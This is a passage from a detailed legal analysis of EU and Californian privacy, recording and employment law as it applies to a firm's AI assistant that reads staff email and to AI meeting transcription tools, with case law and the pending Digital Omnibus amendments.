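Article 9 applies to such data even though nobody here set out to collect it. The engineer's email about physiotherapy contains health data about a child. Other mailboxes will hold sick notes, a request for time off at Eid and messages to a union representative. The Court of Justice has also extended Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could disclose that person's sexual orientation.

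The most difficult ruling for a mailbox assistant is *Meta Platforms*. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Read literally, this would threaten every mail server in Europe, though no regulator treats it that way. An assistant that extracts meaning from each message to assess people is much closer to a social network that builds profiles than a server that stores and delivers messages is.

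The exceptions offer little help. Explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a), has the problems already described, and the people affected here include a child and a ward manager. Article 9(2)(b) covers what an employer must do under employment and social security law, such as administering sick leave, but not advice on project staffing. Another exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but sending an email to one team lead does not make its contents public.

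The firm's best course is to separate sensitive data from the rest before the assistant takes it in. It can leave out personnel and medical folders and union correspondence, and filter the remaining text for sensitive passages. Filters will miss some sensitive facts, especially those that emerge only when someone combines two harmless messages. But the ruling concerned data that the controller could not separate, so a firm that separates most of its sensitive data is in a stronger position than one that makes no attempt.

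### National employment rules under Article 88

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements, including agreements between one employer and its works council. Under Article 88(2), those rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly in relation to workplace monitoring.

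The Court of Justice has twice ruled against using such rules on employee data to avoid the GDPR's requirements. The first case, C-34/21 (2023), concerned schools in the German state of Hesse that livestreamed lessons during the pandemic. The education ministry asked pupils or their parents for consent, but not teachers. For teachers, it relied on a state law that allowed employee data to be processed where necessary for employment. The Court held that a rule which merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions is not a "more specific" rule. National courts must disregard such a rule unless it qualifies as a legal basis under Article 6(3), which covers legal obligations and public tasks.

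C-65/23 (2024) is closer to the firm's situation. A German company copied employee data to its American parent's servers to test Workday, a cloud system for personnel records. A works agreement listed the data it could transfer. According to the employee who sued, the company also sent his salary, tax number, marital status and private contact details. The Court held that a works agreement must satisfy the rest of the GDPR, including the necessity requirements in Articles 5, 6 and 9, and that judges may review this in full. The German Federal Labour Court later awarded him €200. An employer that negotiates a works agreement on an AI assistant gains useful safeguards, but the agreement cannot justify an index the employer does not need.

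Separately, Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute allows tools that can monitor workers remotely only for organisational and production needs, safety or the protection of company assets. Before installing one, the employer needs an agreement with worker representatives or, failing that, authorisation from the labour inspectorate, and individual employees' consent cannot replace either.

On 25 November 2026, the Italian privacy regulator, the Garante, fined the private security company Sicuritalia €2,055,000, partly because it had tracked guards without completing the required labour procedure. *Italy fines Sicuritalia 2.06 million euros over guard tracking* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the company's NavNet app recorded the position of guards' phones and tablets every 120 seconds from July 2017 to June 2026. The Garante had examined the app in 2018 and allowed it with eight safeguards,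 on condition that Sicuritalia completed the labour procedure. The company started the procedure that year but obtained an authorisation only in 2026. The fine followed complaints from three employees. The Garante treated the labour procedure, read with Article 88(2), as a condition of lawful processing in its own right. The guards had also lacked an adequate privacy notice. As of 1 December, Sicuritalia was still deciding whether to contest the fine.

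Ireland has no such authorisation rule, so the general GDPR rules apply to the Dublin office. If the firm opened an office in Milan, it would need the agreement or authorisation before turning on the staffing assistant there. The Italian statute exempts tools that workers use to do their jobs. This exemption might cover the personal assistant, but it is unlikely to cover software that advises managers about the people whose mail it reads.

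The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing apps, by barring their automated monitoring and decision systems from processing workers' private conversations. EU countries had to adopt the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

### What California asks instead

In Sacramento, the firm needs no legal ground to process staff data. Consent matters there mainly for purposes that fail the section 7002 test, which probably include using employees' email to score their performance.

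The CCPA's definition of consent, in section 1798.140(h), matches the GDPR's wording almost exactly, including "freely given", but California has no counterpart to the European presumption against employee consent. The act forbids businesses to retaliate against employees, applicants and contractors who exercise their rights under it (section 1798.125). It is unclear whether declining an optional request counts as exercising a right, so employees in California who fear the consequences of refusing have less legal protection to rely on than employees in the EU.

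California's rules are more detailed about the design of the consent screen. Agreement obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs a person's choice, is not consent. The business's intent is relevant but not decisive. Section 7004 of the regulations requires plain language and symmetry, meaning that the more private option must not take longer or more steps than the less private one. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it gives no way to refuse. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, in part because its cookie tool took two steps to opt out and one to opt back in.

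Staff also have the right to limit how the business uses their sensitive personal information (section 1798.121). Once they do, the business may use it only for what an average person would expect from the goods or services requested, and for a short list of other purposes, such as security. This wording fits customers better than employees, who have not requested any goods.

Sensitive information includes health data, religion, union membership and messages not intended for the business. It clearly includes an engineer's message to her doctor from a work account, but not a message to the firm's general enquiries address.

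Most mail lies between these, and the statute does not define "intended recipient". The firm can argue that a company receives messages only through its people, so a note to a team lead about Thursday absences is a note to the firm. That is reasonable for that email, but applied to all mail, the argument would make the employer the intended recipient of two colleagues' complaints to each other about their boss, which neither of them intended. A sensible test would be whether the writer addressed someone in an official role, but software cannot easily apply it, so the firm would be safer treating colleague-to-colleague mail as sensitive.

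Another exception, in section 1798.121(d), may decide more cases in practice. The right to limit does not apply to sensitive information that a business processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person. The personal assistant that finds an engineer's own messages infers nothing about her, so she has little to limit. But the staffing assistant is designed to infer who is skilled and available. If she objects to it, the firm must comply within 15 business days, pass the instruction to its vendor and wait 12 months before asking her to reconsider. The assistant therefore needs a way to exclude one person's messages, including copies in other people's mailboxes, without rebuilding the whole index.

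### The Digital Omnibus and a legal ground for AI

The European rules on legitimate interests may change. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 included a new Article 88c, which recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Controllers would still have had to show necessity, pass a balancing test and provide safeguards including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The Commission presented its amendments as targeted changes that left the core of the GDPR intact, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*.

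When the member states negotiated Article 88c in the Council, Latvia objected that rules for a single technology undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). The member states removed the article in April, although the EDPB and EDPS had supported it on condition that the text included safeguards, Agence Europe (2026) reported. A compromise text of 21 May brought the idea back, according to Tar and Newman (2026) in *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says*. Denmark was among those that regretted the article's absence, and complained that without it there was little real simplification left for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026).

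The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and the provision is now numbered Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that controllers could process personal data without consent when developing and operating an AI system, on the ground of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Many AI providers already rely on that ground, but its use for training is disputed, and the article would settle the dispute in their favour. White reports that Irish ministers, who led the negotiations, argued that the whole package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness.

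noyb objects that the text makes nearly any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. It dismisses the safeguards as references to duties that apply anyway. It is right about the safeguards: the existing right to object in Article 21, which depends on a person's particular situation, is weaker than the unconditional right the Commission proposed. "Automatically lawful" is harder to accept, since Cornelißen points out that the balancing test is part of Article 6(1)(f) and so remains.

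ETUCE, the education unions' federation, makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a response to a leaked draft. It warns that the article could create a presumption in favour of AI processing before anyone has weighed the facts, and expects more workplace surveillance and profiling to follow. Other union bodies have attacked the whole package. ETUC's *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* predicts invasive tracking, and Ponce Del Castillo, in *The Digital Omnibus*, argues that large American providers would gain while workers would lose out. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that a study for the European Trade Union Institute warns that employers could refuse more access requests.

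Article 88bis would mostly help the Dublin firm show a legitimate interest, which is already easy because its interest in staffing projects well qualifies today. The firm would still have to show why the assistant needs whole mailboxes. A court that accepted the presumption the ETUCE fears would apply it only after that, when weighing the firm's interests against those of its employees.

The new exception for special category data would not cover the index either. As Cornelißen describes it, the exception covers sensitive data that end up in training material incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's output. Searching live mail is a different activity, and the firm cannot realistically delete every sick note from its mail server.

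Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position. Germany had wanted an impact assessment first, among other things. In March, EU leaders asked for a final agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). That deadline will be missed, because Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The *Ranking* by noyb (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments proposed in Parliament on the GDPR and online privacy.

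## Recording and transcribing calls and meetings

Unlike email, most of what people say in a meeting leaves no record unless someone makes one. The law regulates the act of recording separately from how the employer later uses the file, so a firm could have a sound legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR for using a transcript and still commit an offence by recording the meeting.

Recording also captures everyone present. An engineer who turns on a notetaker, software that listens to a meeting and writes it up, records colleagues and customers who never chose to put their words in writing. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026) warns that the transcript of a sensitive meeting may later be disclosed in a lawsuit without the context of the live discussion.

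### What a voice reveals

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published guidance on AI transcription in January and April 2026. The agency generally treats a person's voice as personal data, according to Covington's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription* (2026). In *AI voice transcription*, the AEPD makes an exception for synthetic voices and for voices altered at source so that nobody can identify the speaker. The exception does not cover what the speaker says about people, so disguising voices would do little for a firm that wants names in its minutes.

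Some notetakers create voiceprints, numerical profiles that let software recognise the same speaker in a later meeting. Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify a person uniquely as special category data. A firm using voiceprints this way would need an exception, most likely explicit consent, which employees can rarely give freely. The firm can avoid voiceprints by labelling speakers from their logins, since the meeting platform already detects whose microphone is active. Where several people share one microphone, a generic label such as "Speaker 2" is usually enough.

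Tone can also suggest mood or illness. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so this firm would risk a larger fine than under the GDPR.

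The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A tool that infers irritation from an engineer's voice is therefore banned, but one that infers it from a transcript of the same sentence is not. Article 25 of the GDPR still obliges the firm to switch off the transcript tool, like any other mood scoring. The guidelines also leave customers' emotions outside the ban, but an employee is on the call too, so a vendor that sells customer mood analysis would have to exclude the employee's audio from it.

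### Confidentiality of calls in the EU

Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive (2002/58/EC) requires EU countries to protect the confidentiality of communications. They must forbid anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping or storing a communication without the consent of the users concerned. Since December 2020 this has covered online calling services as well as telephone companies. Article 5(2) allows countries to authorise recording during lawful business practice to provide evidence of a commercial transaction or other business communication. Recording a client's order at a bank fits this exception easily, but recording calls to advise on who should join a project does not.

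The directive is aimed at outsiders. A participant who records her own call is a user, but it is unclear whether her notetaker's vendor is an outsider. The vendor looks like part of the participant's equipment if it transcribes on the firm's instructions and keeps nothing for itself, but more like an outsider if it keeps the audio to train its models.

The directive works through national law, so the answer also depends on where people are. In Ireland, section 98 of the Postal and Telecommunications Services Act 1983 makes interception a crime unless either the sender or the intended recipient has agreed to the recording. A participant in Dublin who secretly records a call therefore does not commit that offence, but a firm that recorded staff without telling them would still breach the GDPR.

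Germany is much stricter. Section 201 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to record another person's privately spoken words without authority, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine. This applies even to people taking part in the conversation, and using the recording or giving it to someone else is also an offence. Heuking's *Legally Compliant Use of AI Transcription Tools in Businesses* (2026) includes criminal law among the things a German company must check before transcribing meetings. The recording offence refers to a sound recording, so software that turns speech into text without saving audio may fall outside it. A cautious firm would not rely on that, since the software has to hold the sound at least briefly.

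### California's all-party rule

Section 632 of California's Penal Code forbids using an electronic device to record or eavesdrop on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. It is part of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which predates the CCPA by half a century. A communication is confidential if any party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

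The threshold for confidentiality can be low. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a woman had called Domino's to place an order and an AI assistant had answered. The assistant's vendor argued that there is no confidentiality interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge pointed to the name, address and credit card number she had also given, and let the claim proceed. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) notes that section 632.7, which covers calls on mobile and cordless phones, does not require confidentiality. The type of phone can therefore decide a case, and Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises companies to audit their call equipment early in a lawsuit.

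A person recorded in breach of CIPA can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving loss (section 637.2), whereas most breaches of the CCPA give individuals no right to sue. If a court counted each person at each meeting as a separate violation, unlawfully recording weekly meetings with three Californians for a year would cost $780,000.

Section 632 of the California Penal Code requires the consent of every party to record a confidential call. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with Californian clients, although Georgia requires only one party's consent. The same reasoning would apply to a host in Dublin who records a meeting with someone in California. The court added that a business does not break the rule if it tells everyone at the outset that it is recording.

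### Whether the vendor is a tool or an eavesdropper

Telling people that the firm is recording may not cover the vendor that runs the software. Section 631 of the Penal Code separately forbids a third party to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. It also makes anyone who employs the eavesdropper liable, so the firm could be sued for hiring the vendor.

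California courts decided who counts as a third party to a conversation in cases about people rather than software. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man who taped his own phone call was not liable, because a participant in a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), someone who listened in on a couple's call at the wife's request could be liable. A transcription vendor resembles both the tape recorder in *Rogers* and the listener in *Ribas*.

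*Ambriz v. Google* is the leading dispute over which comparison is right. Google sells call centres software that transcribes customers' calls live and suggests replies to staff. Misael Ambriz, who had called Verizon, sued under section 631. Google called its software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. The court dismissed the first complaint but in February 2025 allowed an amended one to proceed.

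ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes two tests that courts had used to decide whether a vendor is a third party. Under the extension test, a vendor is a third party only if it uses the data for its own purposes, while the capability test requires only that it could. The *Ambriz* court chose the capability test, reasoning that another clause of section 631 already deals with use and that it would be wrong to read a use requirement into the whole section. The court inferred that Google had this capability because its terms let it use call data for its own purposes if the client gave permission. The judge in *Taylor* later adopted the same test.

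Under the capability test, a firm that withholds permission for training may still not be safe, since Google needed permission too. The firm is in a stronger position if the vendor cannot use the audio, for instance because the speech recognition runs on the firm's own machines. *Taylor* supports this, as it relied on an earlier decision that had noted the lack of evidence that a vendor was "incapable" of using the data for anything else.

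These trial-court decisions concern whether a case may proceed, a stage at which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Holland & Knight (2026) reports rulings for both sides and no clear rule. In August 2026 Google was still trying to have amended claims about the call-centre software dismissed, and the plaintiffs replied that it could not rely on its clients' privacy policies for consent, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

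Vendors have another defence in federal court, where a plaintiff must show concrete harm. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a federal appeals court found no concrete harm in routine website tracking. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a July 2026 ruling that dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed. People whose words appear in a meeting transcript should find it easier to identify such information.

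### The case against Otter.ai

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 in which someone else was using Otter's notetaker. He sued that August, and the court later combined his case with three others. His complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), alleges that the notetaker asks for permission to record only from the host, and from no one if the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform. Otter can email participants a notice beforehand, but that setting is off by default.

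Brewer also alleges that Otter trains its models on the recordings and transcripts, and that its privacy policy leaves it to customers to get permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the combined complaint adds allegations that Otter takes screenshots and makes voiceprints.

Federal wiretap law normally requires only one party's consent, and the Otter user has given it. The plaintiffs rely on an exception for interception with a criminal or wrongful purpose. They argue that taking people's conversations to train a commercial product counts as one, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*.

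Otter replied that it is not an eavesdropper, because it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that nobody had suffered a concrete injury. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee rejected both arguments at the dismissal stage. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that she relied on the allegation that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes. The alleged conduct would meet even the stricter extension test.

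The judge allowed the federal and Californian wiretap claims against Otter.ai to proceed, along with a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, as Mealey's reports in *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Otter broke the law.

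### One meeting, six people

Six people meet online about the hospital project. An engineer and her team lead are in Dublin, and three colleagues are in Sacramento. The hospital's IT manager, who is in Munich that day, joins ten minutes late. The firm wants a transcript so that nobody has to write minutes.

The invitation should tell all six that software will transcribe the meeting, which company runs it, what the transcript is for and how to object. "This call will be recorded" may not be enough. Bleicher and Landis describe a suit against the voice software company SoundHound in which a Californian who heard a similar message argues that it gave her no notice that an AI company would use the call for its own purposes. If the transcript will also feed the staffing assistant, the notice has to include that, and the firm has to justify it as a separate purpose.

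Before turning the software on, the host asks all five participants for consent. Section 632 of the California Penal Code requires consent from every party, not just the Californians, so the host needs it from those in Dublin too. This consent is only for the Penal Code, and the firm's legal basis under the GDPR remains legitimate interests.

Many tools instead show a pop-up inviting people to stay in the call if they agree, as datenschutz notizen describes in *AI Meeting Transcripts*. In California, staying after a clear notice is probably enough for consent. The AEPD does not accept a general notice that joining implies consent, according to one version of Covington's summary. It also wants a visible or audible sign throughout the session, not just a warning beforehand.

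If the software keeps running when the IT manager joins late, it records her before she knows about it. One party's reasonable expectation that a conversation is not being overheard or recorded can make it confidential under section 632, and a German prosecutor could argue that section 201 protects words she spoke in Munich. The platform should hold her in a waiting room until she has read the notice and answered, or pause the transcription whenever someone joins.

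If any participant in a call between Dublin and Sacramento refuses transcription, the software has to stop for everyone, since muting that person's channel would still leave a transcript of people answering them. The engineer in Dublin can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, and the firm would then need compelling grounds to continue, which are hard to find when somebody could take notes instead. Even with such grounds, the firm would lack the consent of all parties that California requires.

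Anyone who objects must be able to stay in the meeting, because an engineer who has to leave to avoid the software misses the discussion of the project she wants to join. If all six had been Dublin staff, the firm would have had more freedom, because Irish law does not require everyone's consent to the recording and the GDPR would let the firm weigh each objection.

### Four ways to build it

| Design | What remains afterwards | Main benefit | Main weakness |
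|---|---|---|---|
| Notes without saved audio | A summary | No voice to analyse later | The software still listens live, and nobody can check its errors |
| Transcript, audio deleted | Every speaker's words | Removes the voice data | Deletion does not cure an unlawful recording |
| Full recording | Words, voices and often faces | Anyone can check what was said | Keeps the most data and allows later voice analysis |
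| Recording that stops on objection | Whatever the software captured before the objection | Makes a refusal effective | People may be afraid to object |

Taking notes without saving audio offers less legal protection than vendors may suggest, even though it looks like the most private option. The GDPR applies to live processing, and section 631 covers learning what people say in transit, whether or not anyone saves the audio. Having no visible bot in the meeting does not help either. A suit filed in July 2026 accuses the notetaker Granola of capturing meetings directly from a user's computer while advertising that other people "won't know it's there". A firm can ban such tools for its own staff, but a customer may be using one on the call.

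Deleting the audio makes transcript errors harder to correct. If the transcript attributes the IT manager's complaint about a late delivery to the engineer, an AI assistant that later reads it may infer that the engineer missed a deadline. The AEPD requires controllers to anticipate such errors and correct them without undue delay. This favours keeping the audio briefly while participants check the transcript, then deleting it.

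The stop function can be added to any of the other three. According to Brewer's complaint, Otter's rival Read.ai lets any participant stop the recording, even one without an account. A junior engineer may still hesitate to stop the recording in front of a customer and her team lead, so the software should not announce who stopped it.

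## What staff must be told and may demand

Transparency in privacy law covers several separate duties. An employer has to tell staff what it will do with their data before it starts. Afterwards, staff can ask for a copy of the data it holds about them and, in some cases, tell it to stop using that data. An employer can handle one of these duties well and another badly. For example, an engineer who receives a clear notice in January will not learn from it why a manager passed her over for a project in March. She could then receive a full copy of her data in May and still be left off the project.

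| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Articles 13 and 14 | Section 1798.100(a) |
| A copy of one's data | Article 15, within one month, or three for complex requests | Section 1798.110, within 45 days, or 90 where necessary |
| Correction | Article 16 | Section 1798.106 |
| Deletion | Article 17, on listed grounds | Section 1798.105, only for data collected from the person, with exceptions |
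| Stopping a use | Article 21, where the ground is legitimate interests | No general right, only specific limits and opt-outs |

### Notice before the assistant starts

When a firm collects data directly from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell them its purposes, its legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. If it later wants to use the data for a new purpose, it must tell them first. The firm must therefore tell staff before the connector starts indexing mail already on the Dublin server.

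Article 14 covers data about a person that come from somebody else. If the ward manager's emails mention a nurse who has never written to the firm, the firm must inform the nurse within a month unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Even then, it must take other steps, such as publishing the information. Tracing everyone mentioned in 600 mailboxes would surely be disproportionate. The ward manager writes to the firm herself, so Article 13 applies to her, and it has no such exception. A link to the information in every staff email signature would reach her with little effort.

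California requires a business to give notice before or when it collects personal information. The notice must list the categories of information, the purposes, how long the business keeps each category, and whether it sells or shares any. Under section 7012 of the CCPA regulations, a business does not have to notify a person if it neither collects information directly from them nor sells or shares their information. If the assistant counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), the business must also give staff a separate notice before using it.

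### What *Bărbulescu* requires of a notice

Neither statute gives much detail on how specific a warning of monitoring must be. *Bărbulescu v Romania*, the case of the engineer whose employer read his chats, is more helpful. In December 2006 Bărbulescu signed company rules that banned personal use of its computers. The company repeated the ban in a notice dated 26 June 2007, which also mentioned that it had dismissed someone for breaking it. Bărbulescu signed the notice between 3 and 13 July, and the company recorded his messages from 5 to 13 July. The Romanian courts never established whether he had received any warning before the recording began.

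Timing was not the only problem. The company had told him what he was not allowed to do, but apparently not how closely it would watch him or that it might read his messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that employers should normally notify staff in advance and be clear about the nature of the monitoring. Safeguards should also prevent an employer from opening the contents of messages unless it has warned staff that it might. If an assistant reads every message for signs of skill, a line in the Dublin staff handbook saying that the firm "may monitor IT systems for security" would fall well short of that standard.

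Notice is only one of six factors that the Court told national judges to weigh, so even a perfect notice would not have settled the case. Judges must also ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked and what safeguards the employee had. One Romanian court had justified the monitoring by citing the risks of damaged IT systems, legal liability and leaked trade secrets. The Court called these risks theoretical because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. It also found that the Romanian courts had not properly considered whether the company could have achieved its aim without reading the messages.

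The judgment binds states rather than companies, but it shows how a European court would approach the whole-mailbox assistant. To assess the extent of monitoring, the Court distinguishes tracking the flow of messages from reading their content, and asks whether the monitoring covers all messages, how long it lasts and how many people see the results. The assistant reads the content of everything, indefinitely, for any manager who asks. The consequences are milder than in *Bărbulescu*, where the engineer was dismissed, but an engineer who keeps missing out on projects may eventually lose her job too.

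### A truthful notice for the assistant

If the firm went ahead with its original plan, a truthful notice to staff would have to say roughly this:

- From 1 March the assistant will read all your email, calendar entries, calls and meetings, including messages you wrote before today.
- It will look for evidence of your skills, experience and availability. Managers in both offices will use its answers when they choose people for projects.
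- It will draw conclusions about you that nobody has written down, and some of them will be wrong.
- It will read what you and others write about your health and family. Filters will remove some of this but not all.
- The vendor, named here, will process the messages on servers in the countries listed.
- The firm relies on its legitimate interest in staffing projects well. It will keep the index and the assistant's answers for the periods stated here.
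- You can see what the assistant has told managers about you, correct it, and complain to the regulator.

Article 21(4) requires the firm to present the right to object clearly and separately from everything else, so that needs its own screen.

Most staff could understand this list, but it is less certain that they would read it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. These figures probably overstate how many employees would ignore a notice, because employees have more at stake and an employer can explain the notice in a meeting.

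An engineer can probably do little after reading the notice. She told her team lead about the physiotherapy because the team lead needed to know. If she had phoned instead, the assistant would have read the call. Neither she nor the firm can predict which of her messages will matter in March. Apart from mentioning such things in the corridor, she can only use the rights on the last line and the separate screen, so the notice is only as useful as those rights.

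Notice is more useful to staff acting as a group than individually. Meta's employees, for example, won their pause button by protesting together. Having to give notice also restrains the firm, because managers who are uncomfortable with the line about health and family can limit what the assistant reads until the line is no longer true.

A better design would tell employees promptly what the assistant has said about them. Whenever it names an employee in an answer, it could record its conclusion and the kinds of source it used on a page that only she can open. She would then learn in March that it had described her availability as limited, in time to correct the manager.

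### "Everything the assistant inferred about me"

Without such a page, the engineer has to make an Article 15 request for everything the assistant has inferred about her. The firm cannot refuse on the ground that these inferences are only opinions. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data.

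An employee who asks what the assistant has inferred about her is entitled to the inferences the firm already holds, which are scattered across several places. It would be a mistake for the firm's staff to type her question into the assistant, because the language model would generate new inferences in reply.

**Managers' chat histories.** The judgement that her availability "looks limited" is in the chat history of the manager who asked about the hospital project. The firm must give her that sentence, and it should suspend deletion of the history as soon as her request arrives, in case the manager clears it first.

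**Other people's mail.** Suppose the assistant also relied on a colleague's email telling the team lead that the employee is "never around when it gets busy". The remark is her personal data, but it also reveals something about the colleague. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others, though recital 63 says that this should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all. In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to a faithful and intelligible reproduction of her data, and to whole documents only where she needs them to understand it. So the firm can extract the sentence and remove the colleague's name, although in a team of six she will probably guess who wrote it. Section 60(3)(b) of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets a controller withhold opinions given in confidence, but few people who write an ordinary work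 email have agreed with anyone that it will be confidential.

When an employee requests her data from the search index, the firm should supply the passages behind the index's numbers, because Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires an intelligible answer and she could not interpret the numbers themselves. Finding the right passages is difficult. A search for her name misses passages that describe her without naming her, such as "the one who leaves early on Thursdays". A search by meaning also brings up other people who leave early on Thursdays, and somebody then has to read their mail to rule them out.

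The **logs** record which managers asked about the engineer and when. In *Pankki S* (2023), an employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer wanted to know which colleagues had looked up his account. The Court of Justice held that he could have the dates and purposes of the searches, but could have the colleagues' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and only if their rights were taken into account. If the engineer suspects that one manager has been looking her up for private reasons, she can argue that she needs that manager's name to exercise her rights.

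The assistant may have scored forty engineers to answer the manager and deleted the scores a second later, in which case the firm cannot disclose them. If the firm kept no final answers either, it would have very little to disclose. Deletion protects staff from a growing file of judgements, but it also hides the judgements that lost them work. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Rijkeboer* (2009), where Rotterdam had kept a resident's data for years but, after one year, deleted the record of who had received it. The Court held that the shorter period was not a fair balance unless keeping the record longer would be an excessive burden. By analogy, the firm should keep the assistant's final answers, and references to the messages they were based on, for as long as a person might reasonably want to challenge a staffing decision.

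An engineer in Sacramento can ask for much the same. California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that the right to know covers inferences a business generates internally. However, section 1798.145(k) excludes information that belongs to another person or that the business keeps on that person's behalf. An employer that treats the mailboxes as its own when it connects the assistant has a weak argument that this exclusion covers colleagues' mail. The right to delete helps her less, because it covers only information the business collected from her, not inferences or colleagues' remarks.

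The GDPR and CCPA both let an employee correct a wrong inference that an AI assistant has drawn about her. If the firm changes only the sentence in her manager's chat history, the assistant may draw the same inference again from the original emails. The firm needs a way to make the assistant retrieve her correction along with those emails.

### A missed deadline in Italy

Employers have mishandled simpler requests than this. On 20 October 2026 the Italian regulator fined a company called Techpartner €25,500, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines a company EUR 25 500 over employee access rights*. A former employee had asked for the personal data that the company processed during their employment, and later complained to the regulator. Techpartner replied about nine months after the request, and only once the regulator had opened an investigation. The late reply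 accounted for €9,500 of the fine.

The other €16,000 was for Techpartner's email policy, which kept leavers' accounts active for three to six months and let the company read incoming messages. The regulator found that this breached the principles of lawfulness, data minimisation and storage limitation, and gave the company 60 days to bring its IT policies into compliance. It did not establish any breach in the complaints about video surveillance and medical information. An AI assistant that kept reading a leaver's mailbox would raise the same objection, so the firm should disconnect each account on the employee's last day.

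### Telling the firm to stop

The Dublin engineer can object under Article 21, because the firm relies on legitimate interests to run the staffing assistant and her son's appointments are a ground particular to her. The firm must then stop processing her data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override hers, or needs the data for legal claims. While it decides, she can have the processing restricted under Article 18.

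This is a higher bar than the balancing test the firm passed at the start, and the firm bears the burden of proof. But objecting could harm her as refusing consent could, by removing her from the managers' list. The software can prevent that. It could keep suggesting her based on the skills register and her free or busy times, which its search of the mail would only have supplemented, and show her entry so that managers cannot tell she has objected.

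In Sacramento, the nearest equivalents are the right to limit the use of sensitive personal information and the right to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT). If neither right covers an engineer, they can still ask the firm to stop, but the firm can refuse.

### Proposed limits on access requests

The Digital Omnibus, which is still under negotiation, may make access requests easier to refuse. The Commission's proposal, as quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, would let a controller charge a fee or refuse a request where someone "exploits the rights conferred by the GDPR for purposes other than data protection". According to Ponce Del Castillo, the proposal also treats "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests as excessive. A request for everything the assistant has inferred about an employee might well fall into that category.

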